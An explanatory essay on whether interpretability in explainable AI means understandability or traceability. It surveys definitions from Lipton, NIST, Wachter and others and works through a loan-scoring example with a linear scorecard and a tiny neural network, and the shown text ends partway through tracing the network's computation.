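# What Interpretability Means in Explainable AI: Understandability or Traceability from Input to Output

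## Why people mean different things by interpretability

In machine learning, interpretability is the quality of a model that allows people to understand it. The term comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people, and standards bodies and lawmakers have since adopted it. People who use the term agree that it has to do with understanding, but they disagree about what a person has to understand.

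Interpretability has two competing definitions. Under the looser one, understandability, a model is interpretable if people can grasp what it does and predict how it will respond, even if they know nothing about its internal structure. Under the stricter one, traceability, a model is interpretable only if someone can follow the computation from input to output.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate a very similar gap with a light switch. A person who knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb has a functional understanding, which is enough to use the lamp and satisfies most people. A person who knows that the switch closes a circuit, and that the current then heats a filament until it glows, has a structural understanding and can apply it to many other circuits. It is less clear which kind of understanding a bank or hospital should have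 of a neural network that helps decide on loans or treatments. A rule requiring structural understanding could make many neural networks hard to use in high-risk AI systems, whose failure can seriously harm health, safety or rights (the EU's AI Act has its own list).

### Models, weights and black boxes

A model is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) adds that the function depends on numbers called parameters, and that training (or "fitting") sets them from data. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both Newton's law of gravity, which has one constant to measure, and language models with billions of parameters.

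In machine learning most parameters are weights, numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs or its own intermediate results. The easiest place to see them is a linear model, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe as a baseline plus a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$\text{prediction} = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the baseline. The sign of a weight determines whether increasing its input raises or lowers the prediction, and its size determines by how much. But if two inputs tend to rise and fall together, their separate weights no longer measure how much each one contributes.

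Suppose a lender scores loan applications on two inputs, the applicant's income x₁ and existing debt x₂, both in tens of thousands of euros, and approves any application with a score of at least 2. The lender has two models to choose from, with numbers invented for the purpose. One is a linear scorecard:

$$\text{score} = x_1 - 3x_2 + 6$$

Its weights are 1 for income and −3 for debt, and its baseline is 6. The other is a small neural network:

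$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 6)$$
$$\text{score} = 2h_1 - h_2$$

The expression max(0, …) keeps a sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Each h is a unit of the network that adds up weighted inputs, applies this rule and passes the result on. Applicant A has an income of 40,000 euros and debts of 30,000, so x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. A scores 1 on both models, and the lender refuses the loan whichever it uses.

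Real banks face the same choice on a larger scale. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the US, lists credit decisions among the AI uses its examiners should evaluate.

A deep neural network has the same kinds of parts as the lender's small one, but far more of them. It passes its input through many layers of simple units, and each layer works on the results of the previous one. Training sets all the weights, so nobody chooses them individually. The intermediate results rarely correspond to anything we have a name for, such as "income" or "debt", and a large network computes an enormous number of them for every output.

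This is why people call such networks black boxes. Sokol and Flach define a black box as a system whose workings are opaque to an observer, who can only study what goes in and what comes out. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, they say this opacity has two sources, secrecy and complexity. If the lender keeps its scorecard as a trade secret, the scorecard is a black box to applicant A but clear to the lender's own staff, and publishing its one line of arithmetic would make it clear to the applicant too. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would make the route from input to output visible, but the route would still be too complex for anyone to follow. Sokol and Flach also doubt that every system either is or isn't a black box, because how opaque a system is depends on who is looking and what they already know. They prefer to speak of a spectrum of understanding.

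### Why people want to understand a decision

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that users want more from a model than good predictions because training usually optimises a simple measure such as accuracy, while they also care about things that are hard to put into a formula, such as legality or safety in unfamiliar conditions.

Lipton gives a medical example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients less aggressive care, removing the cause of their good results. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed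 the problem, since they would have shown the same pattern. Either kind of interpretability might have exposed it. Someone who compared the model's predictions for the same patient with and without asthma would have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and in a simple enough model someone could have found the effect in the parameters.

People want interpretability for other reasons too, and not all of them require the same thing. An engineer who wants to repair a faulty model needs to find the fault. A doctor may be content if the system points to similar past cases, which Lipton notes can be useful evidence even when they do not explain the model's inner workings. A scientist may use a model to generate hypotheses about causes and then test them by experiment. Mumuni and Mumuni add detecting bias and determining who is responsible after an accident. Authors cite trust most readily,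 but Lipton criticizes it as a reason. If trust only means confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already warrants it, and interpretability adds nothing.

Applicant A wants to know why the creditor turned down the application. In the United States, the law requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a denial.

### A term without an agreed meaning

Arguments about the definition of interpretability usually start from Lipton's paper. Many authors were calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton reasoned that either everybody already agreed on the meaning or the term was ill-defined, and found that the literature suggested the latter. Lipton wrote that the word "holds no agreed upon meaning", although conference papers used it as if it were a mathematical term.

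Lipton's best evidence comes from human decision-makers, whom researchers sometimes call interpretable because they can explain what they did. Those explanations are unlikely to describe the brain processes that produced the decision, and may have little to do with them. Humans therefore count as interpretable only if an explanation given afterwards is enough, without knowledge of the mechanism. Lipton concluded that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first choose a specific definition, and distinguished several levels of transparency to help them do so.

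Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, tried to measure the confusion over what interpretability means. They searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four fields (computational linguistics, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science) for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", and adjusted the counts to compare years and conferences. Then they looked at which words appeared unusually often within a window of twenty words around each match.

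Cognitive scientists used the vocabulary much more than the others, near words like "participant", "task" and "effect". In computational linguistics, the nearby words were "features", "examples" and "words", which may reflect an interest in using examples to show what a decision depended on. In the neural-network papers, the nearby words concerned methods, algorithms and results, and Doran and colleagues suspect that these researchers wanted to establish how such systems turn inputs into outputs. The vision papers fell somewhere in between.

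The raw frequencies are weak evidence. A string search counts a sentence like "we explain the notation below" the same way as a claim about explainability, and, as Doran and colleagues point out, cognitive scientists' work is to explain minds. The neighbouring words are better evidence, although word clouds are crude. These words are consistent with a split between researchers who ask how the mechanism works and researchers who ask why a particular input led to a particular output. Doran and colleagues reserved "interpretable" for systems whose mathematical mapping a user can study and understand, which puts their usage close to traceability.

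Later attempts to standardize the vocabulary mostly documented how inconsistent it was. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms that authors often use interchangeably, from "intelligibility" and "transparency" to "sensemaking". In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) compare competing definitions in a long table. They name six publications that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that separate the two words. They cite Lipton's paper in their introduction as an example of interchangeable use and in their literature review as an example of a clear distinction, which may be a slip.

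Graziani and colleagues also tried to resolve this disagreement, drawing on a round table of experts from the technical and social sciences. They defined interpreting a machine-learning system as translating, exposing and commenting on the process that generates its outputs, so that a human can understand the process as a whole. This leans towards traceability, since the process is what people have to understand. Three years later, Mumuni and Mumuni still found no universal consensus. Their own description of an interpretable model covers both models that highlight "some link" between inputs and outputs and models whose mechanism is plain from their architecture. They also say that they will use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely and interchangeably, as others do.

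### The same two words, the other way round

Even writers who draw a careful distinction don't all draw the same one, which makes loose usage a bigger problem. The clearest case is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the agency, bases the distinction between interpretation and explanation on experimental psychology. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store information at several levels of precision at once, from the exact details to a bare "gist", and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful difference. For Broniatowski, an interpretation supplies the gist, which is what an output means in context, given the system's purpose and the goals of the person reading it. An explanation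 describes the mechanism that produced the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

In another of Broniatowski's examples, similar to the lender's, an algorithm recommends that a landlord reject a rental applicant. The explanation gives the type of model and its coefficients, puts the applicant's data into the equation and shows that the resulting probability falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant seems risky because they have no rental history. The applicant can act on that by building up a rental history, without knowing any statistics. In the lender's example, the formula that gave applicant A a score of 1 would likewise be part of an explanation, and "your debts are too high for your income" would be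 an interpretation.

NIST kept this usage in its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, which the agency is now revising. According to *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

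Many machine-learning researchers use the two words the other way round. For Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, an interpretable model has a form constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about its subject. An explanation comes from a second model, built afterwards to account for a black box. The lender's one-line formula is therefore part of the explanation in Broniatowski's terms, but in Rudin's it is what makes the scorecard interpretable. A bank that promised its regulator "an interpretable model" could be promising a sentence that customers understand or a formula that auditors can check.

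NIST's two terms do not match understandability and traceability neatly either. NIST uses interpretability to mean what an output means to a user, whereas understandability also requires that people can predict how the model will respond to other inputs. NIST's explainability is closer to traceability, but "a representation of the mechanisms" could be a rough sketch that does not let anyone follow the computation. In wider use, explainability means the ability of a system, or of a tool added to it, to give reasons for outputs in terms that people can follow.

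The disagreement had not been settled by June 2026, when Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler published their review. They found physicists using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, along with "transparency", "trustworthiness" and several other words. Their own definitions, which they describe as the common usage in AI research, are roughly the opposite of NIST's. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether people can understand or approximate its inner workings. By this standard, Newton's law would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because its form would be the same. Explainability concerns a model's scientific content, and whether people can connect what it has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. They write that it is still an open question whether these are good definitions.

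Gambhir and colleagues and Broniatowski disagree about more than labels. Gambhir and colleagues hold that explainability depends on interpretability, because people must understand some part of a model's structure or behaviour before they can relate it to what scientists know. They accept that this understanding can come from experiments, such as probing how an otherwise opaque model responds under different conditions. Broniatowski instead treats the meaning of an output and the mechanism behind it as separate mental representations, which people form in parallel. The driver who heads for the garage understands what the warning light means without knowing anything about fuel flow.

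## Interpretability as understandability: knowing what a model does without opening it

The wording of the looser definition comes from Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in another survey called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They define understandability as the characteristic of a model that makes a human understand its function "without any need for explaining its internal structure" or the algorithm by which it processes data. In this sense, a customer understands the lender's model if they know that debt lowers their score and roughly how much debt is too much, even if they have never seen a formula.

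Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability separately from understandability, both as the ability to give a meaning in terms a human understands and as the level at which a model makes sense to an observer. But they call understandability the most essential concept in explainable AI and describe interpretability as strongly tied to it, so defining interpretability as understandability goes only a little further than they do.

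Barredo Arrieta and colleagues explain a model's "function" as "how the model works", which sounds like the mechanism that the rest of their sentence excludes. The tutorial they cite for the definition, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), is clearer. It uses "understanding" to mean a functional understanding of the model, as opposed to a mechanistic or algorithmic one, and aims to characterise how a network behaves as a black box without explaining its inner workings. Montavon and colleagues used this distinction to set the scope of their tutorial, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues turned it into a property that a model can have.

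One of the tutorial's techniques for functional understanding is activation maximization, which searches for an input that makes the network respond as strongly as possible, such as the image it classifies most confidently as a particular handwritten digit. In Montavon and colleagues' demonstration, the network classified all of these images with full certainty, but they looked sharp and realistic to a person only when the search also used a model of what real digits look like.

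Sensitivity analysis measures each input's sensitivity as the square of the rate at which the output changes with it. For applicant A, each extra 10,000 euros of income adds 1 to the output score and each extra 10,000 of debt subtracts 3, so income has a sensitivity of 1 and debt a sensitivity of 9. This holds for both the lender's scorecard and its small neural network. Montavon and colleagues warn that sensitivities explain only variation in the output, such as what would make an image more or less of a car to the network, and not what makes it a car.

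Some of these methods use the network's internals. Relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs, but the user sees only a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the decision. "Without opening it" therefore means that the user does not need to know the model's internals, though the software may use them.

### Neighbouring definitions

Other well-known definitions are vaguer about the mechanism. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to ...". A readable formula and a plain sentence about debts could both qualify.

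Biran and Cotton, as quoted in *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), call a system interpretable if a human can understand its "operations", either through introspection or through an explanation that the system produces. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) credits them with a different definition, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Understanding a system's operations sounds like following its steps. The cause of a decision, however, can be a fact about the input, such as a person's debts, and an observer can know it in one case without knowing it in others. Miller's version also makes interpretability a matter of degree.

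Miller separates all this from justification, which explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. If the lender told A that refusing heavily indebted people protects them from default, that would justify the refusal but might have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

Rogha (2023) collects several of these definitions in *Explain to Decide*, a review of research on people who make decisions with the help of AI. Rogha takes interpretability to mean answering "why?" by relating a model's inputs to its outputs, and explainability to mean answering "how?" by describing its internal procedure. NIST makes a similar distinction.

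### Testing whether someone understands

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) points out that people can feel they understand something when they don't, and experiments have shown that explanations can mislead. So asking users whether a model is clear to them isn't enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim list several experiments to run instead. In the weakest, people see pairs of explanations and choose the better one, which measures only their preference. Two others measure understanding more directly.

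In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and a new input and has to predict the model's output, even where the model is wrong. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, so a good doctor who predicted a higher risk would fail the test. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output.

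Doshi-Velez and Kim want these tests to work the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or an account produced afterwards for a black box. This makes the tests suitable for understandability, because a person can pass them without knowing anything about the inside of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, knowing the general patterns. If A learns that 10,000 euros more income would have brought approval, A can answer one counterfactual question about one applicant but may still be very bad at predicting what happens to anyone else.

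*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) formally defines understanding by comparing two systems that receive the same input. If an observer can see only the outputs, one system understands the other on that input when their outputs differ by no more than a small tolerance, δ. If the intermediate results are also visible, the comparison covers the whole sequence of steps, which brings the definition close to traceability. The share of inputs on which the systems agree measures how far one understands the other, and that share shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

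### Inference equivariance

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) made prediction the criterion. In a procedure modelled on the Turing test, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. The formal version is called inference equivariance, and Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, set it out for models that output probabilities. For a model that gives a definite answer, it comes down to one equation:

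$$\tau_Y\big(f(x)\big) = g\big(\tau_X(x)\big) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here f is the model and g is the person's mental model of it. One τ translates inputs into terms the person uses, and the other does the same for outputs. The left side is the model's prediction after translation, and the right side is the person's prediction from the translated input. The person understands the model if the two predictions always match.

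Suppose a bank clerk predicts the lender's scorecard decisions with a rule of thumb that applicants are approved if their income is at least three times their debts minus 40,000 euros. Applicant A's numbers, 4 and 3, stand for an income of 40,000 euros and debts of 30,000. With those debts, the rule requires an income of 50,000, so the clerk predicts a refusal. The scorecard gives A a score of 1, below the threshold of 2, which also means refusal. The clerk's prediction matches the scorecard's result for every other applicant too, because the rule is the scorecard's formula rearranged.

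For the neural network, the same rule sometimes fails. Someone with an income of 20,000 euros and debts of 15,000 would need an income of only 5,000 under the rule, so the clerk predicts approval, but the network gives a score of 1 and refuses. To predict every decision the network makes, the clerk must add the condition that income exceeds debts by at least 10,000 euros. The clerk can apply both conditions without referring to the network's units or weights.

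For the clerk to be sure of that, someone would have to derive the rule from the formula or check every possible applicant. Larger models have too many possible inputs to check. Barbiero and colleagues use the example of black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They overstate the number of checks by comparing it with the number of atoms in the observable universe, but nobody could do them all. The translation can also go wrong. If the clerk leaves mortgages out of "debts" and the model includes them, the clerk will make bad predictions even though the rule is correct.

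Barbiero and colleagues conclude that being able to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. They add three conditions: the model must work from a compressed version of the input that keeps only what matters for the task, its concepts must mean the same as the user's, and its structure must be one the user can reason about. For medical risk scores, they consider it critical that the score moves in only one direction as an input rises, and they rule out deep neural networks without that constraint, however accurate they are.

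Their argument is partly practical, since a compressed input leaves fewer cases to check. But they also object that someone who predicts the model's output correctly may not understand its internal behaviour. A defender of understandability can reply that they are assuming the person needs to understand internal behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

### Counterfactual explanations

If understanding a decision means knowing what would have changed it, the most direct way to explain the decision is to describe that change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving such explanations to everyone subject to an automated decision. In its opening example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have secured it. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led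 to the output and other values that would have led to a different one, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

This fits what psychologists and philosophers have found about everyday explanations. According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't say what. One of Miller's examples is a program that labels pictures of arthropods. To explain why it called something a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes and wings. Applicant A wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than granting it. If A had asked why the lender refused A but approved a neighbour, the answer would have to compare the two applicants.

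To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues turn the training of a model around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output reaches a target:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f_w is the model with weights w, and y′ is the desired output, or target. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the target, and d measures how far the altered input is from the original. The number λ sets how much a missed target counts. Because the formula takes the worst case over λ, any miss is penalized too heavily to be optimal, so the best answer is the closest input that hits the target.

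In practice, software solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of λ. If a change of 10,000 euros in either income or debt counts as a distance of 1, the best altered input for applicant A scores only 1.83 with λ = 1, which is still a refusal. With λ = 100, the score reaches 1.998. Wachter and colleagues' results contain similar small misses. When they looked for changes that would give people a diabetes risk score of 0.5, the method produced scores of 0.51.

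A lot depends on how the method measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input normally varies:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. A change to an input that varies widely between people therefore counts for less. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change few inputs, and people find such answers easier to follow.

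Applicant A needs one more point to get from a score of 1 to the threshold of 2. On the scorecard each 10,000 euros of income is worth a point, so an income higher by 10,000 would do it. Each 10,000 euros less debt is worth three points, so debts lower by about 3,333 would also do it. The network gives the same answers. With the higher income its two units come to 2 and 2, and with the lower debt they come to 4/3 and 2/3, and both pairs produce a score of 2. Which change is closest depends on how much incomes and debts vary:

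| Change for applicant A | New score on either model | Distance if income and debt both have a MAD of 10,000 | Distance if income has a MAD of 20,000 and debt one of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 10,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Debt down 3,333 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Income up 1,000 and debt down 3,000 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Ordinary straight-line distance would favour the mixed change in the last row because it is spread over both inputs. None of the three is the only correct explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several explanations, since a particular person may not be able to make the nearest change.

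The scorecard's simplicity does not help A here. The two models compute the same score near A's position, so their counterfactuals are identical, and A could not tell from them which model the lender uses. Nor do the counterfactuals show how either model treats the applicant with an income of 20,000 euros, whom the scorecard approves and the network refuses.

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get the average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the method gave some students a fractional or negative race, and when the researchers restricted race to its two valid values, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the weighted distance, the answers made sense. One white student would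 have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. A Black student with a below-average prediction would have needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and to be white.

That second answer shows that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. But the counterfactuals for white students, from the same network, never included race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual leaving out an attribute is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They expect large statistical analyses to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

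Another limit is that the method treats inputs as independent, whereas an applicant who earns more might also borrow more. With images, it can find changes that flip the network's answer but are too slight for people to notice. Researchers had already studied this weakness as "adversarial perturbations". The altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones, so Wachter and colleagues think researchers need to know more about what makes an image realistic before relying on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

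### Whether understanding requires the mechanism

Behind counterfactual explanations is a philosophical argument that people can understand a decision without knowing how the model computed it. Put together from Wachter and colleagues' paper, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain why a system reached a decision is to say what the decision depended on.
2. People can describe that dependence using facts outside the system, such as an applicant's income and debts.
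3. Someone who knows enough about it can predict decisions, contest them and act on them.
4. So people can understand a system's decisions without knowing its inner workings.

The first premise draws on the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to say that if someone would stop believing p if q were false, then q explains why they believe p, even if p is untrue. In their example, a person trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it. Likewise, A's debts can explain the lender's refusal even if A would have repaid in full.

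They can support the second premise with their method, which produces such descriptions for networks that nobody can read. They also doubt that the alternative is available. Advanced networks at the time had more than ten million parameters, and human working memory holds around seven items, so there may be no account of the logic behind a particular decision that people could understand.

One can accept the first two premises and still doubt the third, because what counts as "enough" depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs only one counterfactual. But one counterfactual was not enough to show that race affected the law-school predictions, and an auditor who relied on the white students' explanations would have missed the effect. The first premise is also too weak on a more demanding view of understanding, which requires a person to know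 why a dependence holds as well as that it holds.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan considers a different object of understanding, the part of the world that a model describes. Sullivan starts by noting that simple, idealised models seem to help scientists understand things better than complex, opaque ones do, yet more and more scientists use opaque ones. The opening example is a medical model that predicts conditions such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its rivals but is also more opaque. The question is whether doctors learn less about these diseases from it.

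Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, limits understanding from the model, rather than the model's opacity. Sullivan later called opacity largely an external problem, meaning that the inner details matter less than the higher-level features a model relies on and how they relate to its subject. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) explains that, in Sullivan's view, a model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something could come about, until researchers reduce this uncertainty.

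The pneumonia model shows why this is plausible. If it had been a scorecard, every doctor could have read the negative weight for asthma, but they would still have needed to know how hospitals treated asthmatic patients to understand why it was negative.

This supports the case for understandability less than it may seem. Knowing how a model relates to its subject is useful to a scientist studying disease or a bank studying default, but applicant A wants to understand the lender's decision, which a well-supported theory of default would not explain. Sullivan also qualifies the claim in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that greater inductive risk, meaning greater harm if a conclusion turns out to be wrong, calls for more transparency inside the model as well as better evidence outside it. That qualification would apply to high-risk systems.

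Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reach a similar conclusion by separating explanation from understanding. On one of several established accounts in the philosophy of science, an explanation is a valid deduction from a law and some observed facts. For example, we can deduce that a steel ball will move across a table from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. This deduction is an explanation whether or not anyone finds it helpful.

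An explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. If the law is replaced with a thousand smaller laws that together imply it, the deduction is still valid, although it is harder to follow. Erasmus and colleagues make the same case for the other established accounts of explanation and conclude that neural networks are explainable however large they get. They disagree with the philosopher Andrés Páez, who thinks that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. Erasmus and colleagues argue that if there is a trade-off with accuracy, more accurate models are harder to understand but no less explainable.

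Erasmus and colleagues' remedy is interpretation, which they define as something people do to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. The new explanation can cover all or part of the original, and it can preserve or approximate the original's structure. As with Broniatowski, applicant A's arithmetic counts as the explanation and the plain sentence about debts as an interpretation. The philosopher John Zerilli also applies the term "interpretable" to explanations rather than systems. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, he calls an explanation interpretable if the person affected by the decision can understand it.

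On Erasmus and colleagues' account, A can understand the decision without seeing the arithmetic, as understandability requires. But somebody must already have an explanation to interpret. Wachter and colleagues' method does not need one, because it produces a statement about A's income and debts directly from the model.

### Understandable to whom?

Defining interpretability as understandability makes it depend on the audience, which is an obvious objection to the definition. If a statistician understands a model but a loan applicant doesn't, it is unclear what a lender would mean by calling the model interpretable.

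Those who define interpretability as understandability generally accept that it depends on the audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say understandability depends on the human as well as the model, and they include "a certain audience" in their definition of explainability. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* goes further and counts something as an explanation for a group only if any representative member can process it. Spoken directions from a navigation system explain nothing to a deaf driver, and a complicated explanation may fail because its audience has too little time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two terms by audience, defining explainability as explanation for ordinary people and interpretability as explanation for theorists.

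Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can depend on the user and still be exact. They imagine a model with two yes-or-no inputs whose output is high only when exactly one of them is "yes". A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot predict all its outputs. In any weighted sum, the totals for "neither" and "both" add up to the same as the totals for the two single cases, but this model's outputs are low for the first pair and high for the second. A researcher who can also add a correction that applies only when both inputs are "yes" can predict every output. It can therefore be proved that the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

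This is their reply to a view they attribute to the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability will ever exist. A related paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), makes the user an explicit part of the theory. Applying the theory means first describing the user, which might be an expert, a group of people or another AI system, and then deriving what a model must be like to be interpretable to that user. Different starting points give different but consistent theories, much as different postulates give different geometries.

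This answers the charge of vagueness, but someone still has to choose the audience. A lender that tests its model on its own analysts may get a very different result from one that tests it on applicants, yet both could call the model interpretable. The mathematics also depends on an assumption about which rules a user can reason with, and the lender can check that assumption for its real applicants only by testing them.

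## Interpretability as traceability: following the steps from input to output

The stricter definition requires that a person can follow how a model reaches its decisions, as well as predict them. Doran and colleagues use "interpretable" in a sense close to this. They require that a user can see the model's mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs and has enough technical knowledge to understand it. A regression model qualifies because it weights and adds its inputs, as the lender's scorecard does, and a user can compare the weights to see how much each input matters. A deep neural network may learn its own features and pass them through non-linear functions, which Doran and colleagues think most users are unlikely to be able to interpret.

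They use a separate word, "comprehensible", for systems that produce words or pictures along with the output, so that the user can relate the output to properties of the input. Such a system can be completely opaque inside, so comprehensibility is close to understandability. They compare both kinds of system to a doctor, who explains a diagnosis to a patient by mentioning a few important test results. The doctor can also outline for colleagues the technical steps from symptoms and results to the diagnosis, so that they can check whether the evidence supports it.

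Because the definition refers to users, it depends on the audience just as understandability does. Some definitions combine the two ideas. Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?* defines an interpretable model as one that lets users "trace the reasoning process" or understand which inputs influenced the output and why. The first criterion describes traceability, but a good counterfactual explanation might satisfy the second.

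### Lipton's three levels

Lipton made the idea of following a model more precise by dividing transparency into three levels. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the choice of time limit doesn't make an enormous difference.

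A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, one point in the tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs must be meaningful too, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Even weights that look meaningful can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

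The remaining level, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how the training methods for deep networks worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes this as an open difficulty. Even designers with full access to the training process might not understand how their network learns. The paper uses complexity science to examine sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback and dependence on context, three properties that make natural systems hard to understand.

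Algorithmic transparency in this sense is not part of traceability, because it concerns how training produces the weights, not how the finished model uses them. But the term's meaning has shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) follows Lipton's framework but calls a model algorithmically transparent if its mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny.

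Researchers still use the other two levels as working requirements. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires both. A biologist should be able to work out a prediction step by step in reasonable time, and each part of the model should represent something meaningful, such as the presence of a specific sequence pattern. The biologist can then check the prediction against known biology and plan experiments that edit the DNA at the relevant place. The paper rejects post-hoc explanations for this purpose because a list of influential features does not show the rules or steps the model used. Billa et al. limit the depth of their standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

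### Three strengths of the demand

A rule that someone must be able to follow a model's computation could therefore mean any of three things:

1. Recording: software can store every operation between the input and the output.
2. Decomposability: every step has a meaning that people can state in words.
3. Simulatability: a person can carry out the whole trace by hand in reasonable time.

Any deterministic neural network, which always gives the same output for the same input, meets the recording demand because it performs a finite series of additions, multiplications and comparisons, and software can write each one to a file. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes the same point about computer programs in general, whose path of execution "can always be traced". If a system also draws random numbers, as chatbots usually do when they choose the next word, software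 can record those too. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) takes a similarly weak condition from Zerilli, under which any working model is "tractable" in so far as a computer can run it.

So recording rules out no neural network, and anyone who thinks that traceability would exclude them must have decomposability or simulatability in mind. (Laws and standards also use "traceability" for event logs and for records of training data, which are different things again.)

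### Tracing applicant A through the network

The lender's small network has two units, h₁ and h₂. For applicant A, with an income of 40,000 euros and debts of 30,000, the whole trace is:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 4 - 3) = 1$$
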